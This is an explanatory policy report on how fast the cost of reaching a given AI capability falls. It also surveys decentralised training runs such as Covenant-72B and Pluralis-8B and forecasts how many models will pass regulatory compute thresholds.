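Researchers disagree widely about g, partly because they measure different things. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods would bring to the most capable models at fixed compute. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing ability. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable and can use existing models to generate training data. It is also more relevant to how many developers can reach a given ability.

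Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, which was long the standard figure. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 for this estimate, based on updated data.

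The main obstacle to a better estimate is that most tests of AI soon become useless because models reach the top score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they assume that

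C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's ability and F its training compute. The number k expresses how much additional compute helps, and b expresses the quality of the algorithms and data. To measure k, one needs models that a developer trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

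Small errors in k change this result greatly. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall a year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold fall, and the confidence intervals for the three families together run from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much. When they followed the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

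Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, took a more direct approach for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took a series of scores on an index that averages ten tests. For each score, he picked out every model that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a score falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards the lines he trusted more shows a 57-fold fall, which he rounds to 60.

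The individual lines range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall a year, and one critic took this as a sign that the method is unreliable. The steepest line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute by Epoch AI's estimates. A week of progress can't plausibly explain that difference. The critic suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result, because many people believe their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew that objection.

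Another objection is that developers may train newer models with popular tests in mind, which makes progress look faster than it is. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, so part of the cost has moved from training to use. Scher considers this unimportant for catastrophic risk, because using a model for a single task is usually cheap. The critic replied that the cost of use does matter for the hardest tasks that models can do today. The two ended up fairly close. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a twentyfold fall in the compute needed for one particular score, and the critic forecast about thirteenfold. The critic also accepted that threefold is too low an estimate for catch-up progress. Scher's overall estimate is twentyfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 200-fold.

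Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 and the caveat that the guess might change from day to day. A simple comparison suggests a lower figure of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a widely used test of general knowledge.

### Gains that depend on scale

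All these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. Experiments reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the share can grow with the size of the run. They compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older type of network it replaced. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the factor would exceed 20,000, an average gain of 2.23 times a year for large runs. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000 figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

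The same research finds that for training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only twentyfold in ten years, less than hardware did. Much of the measured progress would then have come from a few inventions that help only developers with a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, ability would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing.

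This is somewhat reassuring about the number of developers. If the largest investors gain most from new methods, the performance effect is stronger and the access effect weaker than a single value of g implies. But researchers who can't get more compute may look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. Epoch AI's article argues that developers now filter their data carefully and generate some of it with other models, and that this may account for most of the gain. A small developer could get much of that gain too, especially if it can learn from a stronger model's outputs.

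Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that estimates still differ by an order of magnitude. Tadepalli needs the figure to judge whether AI systems that do AI research could accelerate progress without more compute or more human researchers. This happens in none of the simulations where efficiency gains are in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those where they are in the fastest fifth. If it did happen, past values of g would be a poor guide to future ones, and abilities could spread much faster than any of the estimates above implies.

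### What published costs leave out

Training a model to a given level of ability has become cheaper, even as the best models have become more expensive. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. Developers have put the money they saved, and much more, into better models, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that the compute used in the largest training runs could be about 3,000 times higher by 2030 if it keeps growing at its recent pace.

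Figures for training costs usually cover only the compute for one training run. The $4.6 million for GPT-3, for instance, is an estimate of what the compute would have cost in the cloud. It leaves out staff and the experiments that precede a large run. Those experiments can be expensive because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error.

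Estimates of efficiency have similar gaps. Scher's data generally exclude training after pretraining, although he thinks this is less than a tenth of the total for most of the models. When a small model learns from a larger one, analysts typically count only the small model's compute. The result looks like a large gain in efficiency because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

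A newcomer who budgets only for the published cost of a model will therefore probably run out of money. But newcomers needn't repeat every failed experiment of the company they are imitating, especially if it has published its methods. They have to pay more than the cost of the final run but less than the first developer's full cost.

### From $100 million to $1,000

In Chan and colleagues' example, a $100 million model becomes available for $1,000 after about 12 years. The cost has to fall by a factor of 100,000, which takes 5 / log₁₀ g years if it falls by a factor of g each year. The table below repeats the calculation with the newer estimates. The last column also assumes that hardware price performance keeps doubling every two years, as it did between 2006 and 2021.

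| Annual fall in compute | Source of the rate | Years to $1,000 | Years if hardware also gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | Chan and colleagues (computer vision) | 12.5 | 9.1 |
| 3x | Ho and others, 2024 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 16x | Scher, median | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 60x | Scher, weighted average | 2.8 | 2.6 |

These periods come from extrapolating far beyond the data. Chan and colleagues' $100 million model is GPT-4, which scores 21.5 on the index that Scher used. He found that the compute needed for a score of 20 fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and July 2025. At that rate the cost would reach $1,000 after 5.4 years, in the summer of 2028. But the fitted line covers a fall of only about 150-fold. The remaining fall, of nearly 700-fold, is a guess based on the trend continuing.

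Progress may slow down or stop well before the cost reaches $1,000 if the largest savings are available only in large training runs. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A run at $1,000 would have to use about a hundred-thousandth of that, or 10^20 FLOP, which is roughly what AlphaFold needed and far less than GPT-3 did. The shorter periods in the table are better treated as a reason not to rely on having 12 years.

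Few malicious groups would have to wait for the cost to fall to $1,000. Thousands of companies and some criminal organisations could presumably afford to train the model at $1 million, a hundredth of the original cost. The cost would reach that level in 4.2 years if it fell threefold each year, or in two years if it fell tenfold.

### How far followers trail

Comparing models directly doesn't require knowing how much compute each took. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that the ten best lay within about 0.2 units of one another. They conclude that several leading laboratories are probably only a few months apart.

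Advanced open-weight models trail the best models by only several months, according to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, came close to matching OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less training compute. These comparisons rely mostly on test scores, so the real gap is larger if trailing developers tune their models to the tests.

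A lag of several months is much shorter than any period in the table above because DeepSeek and similar companies also invest heavily. By the earlier formula, a follower six months behind at g = 10 has about a third of the leader's compute. Once such a company publishes its weights, everyone else has the ability too, including people who could not have trained a comparable model for many years. As long as well-funded developers keep releasing open-weight models, the time available to prepare for a new capability depends mainly on their decisions and less on what training costs an individual. If thousands of people can each afford to train their own model, by contrast, an evaluator has no single release to examine.

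### Restricting the spread or preparing for it

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. People who consider this period valuable disagree about how to use it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states should keep AI capabilities that could serve as weapons away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they already guard the materials for nuclear weapons. Governments would keep track of advanced AI chips, and companies would protect their models' weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. Pilz and colleagues mention a related measure, in which cloud companies verify their customers' identities and shut down models that cause harm.

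Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that attempts to stop AI capabilities from spreading are bound to fail as training gets cheaper. As more people can afford to build a given capability, a government has to watch more of them, and its controls become more intrusive. Toner would use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare society for it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restrictions would also concentrate AI in a few companies and so create single points of failure. They prefer to make society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences where attacks occur. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and others, sets out how a society can avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them or remedy the damage afterwards.

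The estimates of g matter to this dispute. By the earlier formula, a restriction that leaves a group with a tenth of the compute it could otherwise obtain delays it by 2.1 years if g is 3, but by less than seven months if g is 60. *The Closing Window* (2026) accepts that compute-based restrictions will work only for a limited time, because governments would have to keep lowering their compute thresholds and dangerous training runs would eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were enough for such a run, the restrictions would probably be unworkable. One can conclude from this that governments shouldn't rely on restrictions, or that they should act while restrictions still work and also slow the progress of algorithms.

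Supporters of restriction can reply that some capabilities favour the attacker so strongly that preparation won't be enough. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Defence can also be intrusive. Protecting people from manipulation by AI might require software that reads their private messages, and automatic defence against cyberattacks might need access to sensitive networks. If a model is uncontrollable, it's hard to see how society could adapt to having many copies of it.

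Those who favour preparation can answer that models are only one ingredient of an attack. Governments can require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, and can control laboratory equipment. These measures work no matter who trained the model or how cheaply, and they don't require anyone to find every developer. Chan and colleagues suggest developing antivirals that work against many viruses, and strengthening the rules on who is liable for harm. Their 12 years might be enough time to do both, but several months would not be unless the work had started long before the capability appeared.

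Restriction and preparation can also support each other. Heim and Pilz expect governments to need defences in any case, but think it may sometimes also be rational to buy time by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. The argument for buying time is strongest when a year's delay would let people finish a specific defence, and weaker when nobody knows what the defence would be. Limits on compute also achieve little if a developer outside their reach publishes the weights of an equally capable model a few months later, so a government that wants to buy time has to influence release decisions as well as access to chips.

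## Trials of training one model on many owners' computers

In 2023, Chan and colleagues discussed pooled training largely as a future possibility. Since then, several companies have organised training runs over the internet on computers belonging to many owners.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Companies train a large model on thousands of chips at once. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. Each machine then computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The machines average their gradients, make the same change to every copy and begin the next step. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so the machines exchange a huge amount of data at every step.

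Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that data-centre links carry hundreds of gigabits a second with delays of a few microseconds, while volunteers' home connections carry hundreds of megabits at best, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. For a model with billions of parameters, one exchange over a home connection takes tens of minutes, while a data centre completes the whole training step in less than a second. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, because each of the 235,000 exchanges would take about eight days.

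Ordinary training also stops whenever a machine fails, because no machine can begin the next step until all of them have finished the last. While training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A company can replace the broken machine and restart from a saved copy of the model, but in an open run over the internet, where machines leave every few minutes, participants would spend most of their time restarting.

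### Training alone and averaging the results

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and others published DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections. Each participant trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps, then sends the others the total change in its parameters. The participants average these changes, apply the average to the shared model and start another round. Douillard and colleagues found that participants could train alone for up to 500 steps at a time with only a small loss of performance, which cuts the data they exchange by a factor of 500.

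The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the damage grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as training with 1.5 times less compute. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need six times the compute of a centralised run to reach the same performance. The 100,000 people in Chan and colleagues' example would need about nine times the compute of a centralised run, so each would pay around $9,000 towards the $100 million model instead of $1,000. This extrapolates a long way from eight participants, but it suggests that a few large contributors can share a training run much more efficiently than many small ones can.

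SparseLoCo, a later method, also makes each update much smaller. The company Covenant AI used it to train Covenant-72B, which it released in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the procedure. At the start of a round, every participant has the same parameters, θ. Participant r trains alone for 30 steps, reaches the parameters θ_r and calculates the change:

Δ_r = θ − θ_r

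It adds the part of its earlier changes that it has not yet sent, e_r, and compresses the sum:

S_r = Q(Top-k(0.95 e_r + Δ_r))

Top-k selection divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 largest changes in each block. Q then rounds each of these to a 2-bit value, which can take only four levels. The participant sends the result, S_r, and stores whatever the compression left out:

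new e_r = 0.95 e_r + Δ_r − S_r

This last step is called error feedback. A change that is too small to send in one round can build up over several rounds until it is large enough. Finally, every participant downloads the others' updates and applies their average:

new θ = θ − α × (average of all S_r)

The step size α was 1 for most of the run. Every participant then has the same model again.

Each of the 64 values sent from a block takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Participants also communicate only once every 30 steps, so they send about 4,400 times less data than if they exchanged full gradients at every step.

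### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

The first well-known run with DiLoCo on many owners' machines was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, in 2024. The 10-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Up to 14 participants trained it at a time, with 112 Nvidia H100 chips between them, and Prime Intellect decided who could join. They alternated between about 38 minutes of training and about eight minutes of exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 82% of the time.

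INTELLECT-1 was a weak model, answering 32.7% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. But Epoch AI rates it about as highly as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which its developer trained with similar compute at around the same time, so INTELLECT-1's small scale explains its weakness better than the training method does. Greater size alone didn't much help the next project, Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that the company Nous Research was training over the internet. A version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2%.

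Covenant-72B was much larger, with 72.7 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens. People could join without approval through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards them for contributing computing power, but in practice they needed at least eight B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of 17 and a maximum of 20 in each round. Participation was lower than planned for part of the run, so Covenant AI extended the training schedule.

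Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give this figure for ordinary internet connections with upload speeds of 110 megabits a second and download speeds of 500. Those speeds are hard to reconcile with 70 seconds of communication. At 146-fold compression, an update for this model is about 2 gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to upload, and downloading the other participants' updates would take around ten minutes. The times would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes, in which case the connections were eight times as fast as stated.

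Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's similarly sized LLaMA-2-70B. LLaMA-2-70B did better on several other tests, including HellaSwag, in which a model chooses a sensible continuation of a text (84.3% against 80.6%). Covenant-72B trailed on MMLU too, at 62.5%, until Covenant AI switched to a richer mixture of instructions, code, mathematics and other text for the last 1% or so of the training tokens. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the two models learned from different data.

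A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Covenant-72B this gives

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP that some rules use as a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, used about 1,000 times the compute of the largest decentralised runs. The top of its range for those runs is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would put Grok 4 at around 6 × 10^26 FLOP, over 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

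LLaMA-2-70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the same rule. Covenant-72B reached a similar level with 57% of that compute, but nearly three years later. If the compute needed for a given ability had fallen only threefold a year, an efficient developer could have matched LLaMA-2-70B with about 5% of its compute by then. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences from comparable models mainly to data and training recipes. If they are right, groups like theirs could build considerably better models from the same pooled computers by adopting methods that other developers already use.

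0G Labs (2026) disputes the claim that Covenant-72B was the largest decentralised training run. The company announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 with China Mobile, over connections of one gigabit a second. But training compute also depends on the amount of data, and this model would have needed about 750 billion tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute. 0G Labs began retraining the model in public in March 2026 and promised to release the weights and test results, which should make its claim easier to judge.

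### Pluralis-8B and consumer hardware

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require each participant to have enough memory for a full copy of the model, which is a drawback for people with ordinary computers. Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, avoids this by splitting the model into seven stages, each a group of consecutive layers, and having each machine hold only one stage. A coordinating program sends a passage of text through one machine in each stage, then sends the error signal back along the same route so that each machine can adjust its own layers.

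Passing intermediate results between stages would normally be far too slow over the internet. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, each stage would have to send 671 megabits, which takes over three seconds on a connection of 200 megabits a second. Pluralis builds the model so that about 50 numbers per token carry the same information as 5,120, a hundredfold reduction. Several machines hold copies of the same stage, and they average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps while training continues.

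Avraham and colleagues trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Contributors provided 330 machines, about 60 of which were active at any time. Over half had an RTX 4090 or 5090, which are gaming graphics cards. The run could not accommodate everyone interested, and 404 of the 612 computers that tried to join never got in.

Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting those who returned. At one point a large number left together, and training recovered within a few thousand steps without any intervention. In separate experiments with a smaller model, training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of machines completed the averaging, and sped up again after the organisers removed the failing ones. An authority trying to stop such a run by disconnecting participants would therefore have to find and disconnect many of them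 and keep others from replacing them.

The run produced 63% as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a standard H100 cluster training a similar model, so it needed about 1.6 times the computing power to match the cluster's speed. This is close to the best result of the method that Chan and colleagues cited in 2023. The model's training error stayed close to that of a centralised reference run. But the reference run used the same compression and lasted less than half as long, so the comparison doesn't show how much the compression affected the error. In a shorter test with a model of about a billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found no visible harm from the compression.

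The costs were less widely shared than one might assume from the number of contributors. Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, which provided 30% of the total computing power. It also had four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were similar to the contributors' machines or somewhat better, the company supplied about half of the total.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
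|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Outside machines or groups at a time | Up to 14 | Up to 20 | About 60 |
| Minimum hardware | Eight H100 chips in a typical node | Eight B200 chips | One graphics card with 24 GB of memory |
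| Approval of participants | By the organiser | None | Automatic checks |

Pluralis-8B used about half as much compute as INTELLECT-1, so its importance lies in the kind of hardware it used. Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models would suit their method better. Doubling the width of the model's layers doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. This advantage shrinks if the model needs more stages to fit into contributors' memory, because the data for each passage of text must then cross the internet more times.

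People can also share the work of improving a finished model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect started from the existing model QwQ-32B and had over 800 machines generate attempts at solving problems. A smaller set of machines then trained the model on those attempts. Epoch AI explains that this works well over slow connections because the attempts remain useful even if they come from a version of the model that is a few steps old. Generating the attempts took four times as much computing as training on them. But Prime Intellect, which specialises in decentralised training, later trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

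### What the organisers checked

An open run needs protection against participants who are careless, dishonest or hostile. In each round of Covenant-72B, a program called the validator tested a sample of the updates by applying each one to the model and measuring whether the model then predicted a small batch of text better. Each participant had its own portion of the data, and the validator also compared the model's improvement on that portion with its improvement on other text. If the model improved more on the other text, the participant had probably copied somebody else's update, and the validator gave it a negative score. The software also scaled all updates to a similar size so that no participant could dominate the average.

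These checks protect the quality of the model and ensure that participants earn their rewards, but they don't test for safety. Training on text about chemistry or hacking helps a model predict similar text, so an update that brought it closer to a dangerous capability could receive a good score. Pluralis's software instead verified that each machine had enough memory and a fast enough connection, ran an unmodified copy of the program and belonged to an identifiable account. This makes sabotage harder but doesn't show what the finished model can do.

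Neither technical report describes an evaluation for dangerous capabilities or misalignment. Lidin and colleagues report tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, and instruction following. Avraham and colleagues judge their run mainly by its training error, since they wanted to show that the system works. The teams may have done other tests without reporting them. Models at this level probably add little hazard, because much more capable open-weight models were already available in 2026. But a group could use the same procedure to train a far more capable model, and nothing in the procedure would require anyone to test it for danger.

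Chan and colleagues feared that an anonymous collective would have nobody to carry out such tests. That was not the obstacle here, since a known company organised each run and could have tested the finished model or paid someone else to do so. Most of the participants, however, were anonymous or nearly so. Lidin and colleagues counted theirs by blockchain identifiers, which can change owners, so they know only the minimum number of people involved. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators, many of whom they don't know personally, and they hope eventually to run training without any central organiser. (Legal responsibility for such a run is a separate matter.)

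### Who held the complete model

The methods also differ in how many people end up with a copy of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* notes that in the early volunteer run that took 22 days, every machine had the full weights. The same was true of Covenant-72B. If an evaluator had found a danger halfway through, dozens of participants would already have had a copy. Covenant AI also published the final weights and intermediate versions, so anyone with enough chips can continue training from one of those versions.

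In Pluralis-8B, each contributor held one of seven stages, so no contributor had the complete weights. Pluralis had machines in every stage and stored copies of their weights at regular intervals, so it could presumably have assembled the model, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the complete weights. The company could also remove a contributor by declining to renew the digital credential that other machines required. While training depended on Pluralis, an overseer could therefore ask one organisation for access, test results or a halt.

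Pluralis eventually wants the network to train and run models whose weights nobody can extract. Contributors could then charge for the use of a model they own together. Such a model would avoid some of the dangers of an open-weight release. An evaluator could still test it by sending it questions, but couldn't obtain the weights to examine it more closely. If the network had no central organiser, nobody would have the authority to correct or withdraw the model after a bad result.

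### How far decentralised training could grow

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. If that rate continued and the largest runs of any kind kept growing fivefold a year, decentralised runs would close the thousandfold gap between them in about five and a half years, in 2031.

Slow connections probably won't prevent much larger runs. To reduce communication, INTELLECT-1 used only DiLoCo and 8-bit updates. Epoch AI calculates that 4-bit updates containing only a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times as large. Because the best amount of training data grows in proportion to model size, such a run would use about 64 times the compute. Sending updates while training continues, instead of pausing to send them, could multiply that by another four, for a total of about 1.5 ×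 10^25 FLOP. Covenant-72B was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1 and its participants spent much less time waiting, which supports the estimate of model size.

It's harder to find enough computers. The world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the largest data centres had less than 2% of them each. But a decentralised project can attract only a small part of the rest, and Epoch AI uses two other networks to estimate how much:

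- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second at its peak. In 100 days this would amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to what GPT-4 took.
- Bitcoin's network comprises about $30 billion of equipment. That much money could build an AI data centre big enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would still have been among the largest in 2025.

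Both comparisons are generous. Folding@home had the appeal of medical research, and the estimate assumes that a training run could use all of its computing power. Bitcoin miners' specialised chips can't train AI, so that comparison shows only how much money a decentralised network can attract when it pays well. Covenant AI similarly pays participants through a blockchain.

Epoch AI concludes from these cases that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their 2025 compute, and that rapid growth could last another three to six years. If compute grew 20-fold a year, though, runs would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised training to catch up with the frontier this decade. The largest companies can afford efficient data centres and have little reason to train over the internet, so decentralised training will probably remain the work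 of smaller companies. Even with equal compute, their models would be somewhat worse because of the compression and the less frequent averaging.

The runs of 2026 suggest that growth is slower than Epoch AI projected. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 about 15 months later, which is roughly fivefold growth a year. At 20-fold a year, it would have used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times what it did use. The compute used by the largest centralised runs also grows fivefold a year, so decentralised training wouldn't catch up at that pace. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and a single well-funded project could change the result. But growth since 2020 began from a tiny base, so there was never much reason to expect it to continue at the same rate.

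Covenant-72B's network was slower than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI put its speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. The training run took about 6,200 rounds of 21 minutes each, or three months. Dividing the total compute by that time gives 6 × 10^16 FLOP a second, about 5,000 times slower than the data centre and 40 times slower than Folding@home at its peak.

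A decentralised group could still build a hazardous model, but later than the leaders. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a group with a thousandth of the leader's compute would reach that ability about three years after the leader. Covenant-72B roughly fits this estimate. In March 2026 it was comparable to a model from July 2023, which had itself trailed the best models of its time.

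Decentralised runs may pass compute thresholds before they catch up with the frontier. Starting from Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised run would pass 10^25 FLOP in early 2028 if compute grew fivefold a year, and in spring 2027 if it grew 20-fold. Epoch AI warns that many proposals for regulating AI assume that developers train large models in a few big data centres, where governments can easily track the chips. If a run used hundreds of machines in different countries, the authorities might not know about it until somebody published the model.

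## Counts and forecasts of models and developers

Every model that researchers have so far identified as trained with more than 10^25 FLOP comes from an individual company. Epoch AI lists 33 of them, the newest from May 2025. To find them, its researchers reviewed recent releases by seven companies that had enough chips to train one: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. They also checked the top scorers on common tests and leaderboards, including Chinese ones, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

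The 33 models come from 12 developers. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five, so three companies account for more than half. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu made two each. Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Saudi Aramco made one each. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 appear to have passed 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

Most of the figures are rough, because few developers say how much compute they used. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Where it can, Epoch AI calculates compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Otherwise it often infers compute from test scores. On models whose compute is public, this method is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B,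 but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI also names 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be.

Many more models have used over 10^23 FLOP of training compute, which costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found 81 from 18 countries, plus 86 possible ones. They searched the web in 15 languages besides English, and their Chinese searches found many models they hadn't known about. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models by July 2025, with another 126 possible, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The total, including possible models, had nearly doubled in 15 months, though some of the increase may come from better searching.

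Companies alone developed 71 of the 81 models in the 2024 count, and universities alone developed two. Developers had published the weights of 38 of the 81, but the largest of these was trained with only about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Later that year, Meta released the open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained with almost twice GPT-4's compute.

### Two ways to forecast the count

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, treat the world's AI compute as a budget and work out how many models it can pay for. Their method has five steps:

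1. They let the total compute used for AI grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold growth and the 6.3-fold growth in training compute between 2017 and 2023, with three times as much weight on the forecast.
2. They assign 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models that developers release. The rest goes to running models, research experiments and other uses.
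3. They draw at random the share of training compute that the year's largest run takes, mostly between 5% and 50%. In 2020, GPT-3 took 46%.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of past years. Models within a factor of ten of the largest run get about 90%, those between ten and a hundred times smaller get about 9%, and so on.
5. They fill each size band with randomly chosen models until its compute runs out, then count the models above each threshold.

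They repeat the procedure 1,000 times to get a range of outcomes.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first calculates the compute of the largest training run from the price of the computing cluster, its computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, and the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year until then. It then extrapolates how many notable models developers publish each year (162 in 2030) and how many of those use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute (11 in 2030). Finally, it draws that many models from the historical distribution of sizes and counts those above each threshold.

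Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. To be notable, a model must be highly cited, expensive, widely used, historically significant or the best of its time at something. The table gives the median forecasts of the cumulative number of models released, with Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals in brackets.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI |
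|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 |

Epoch AI also projects 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 in a conservative scenario, where investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up, and 528 in an aggressive scenario, where investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

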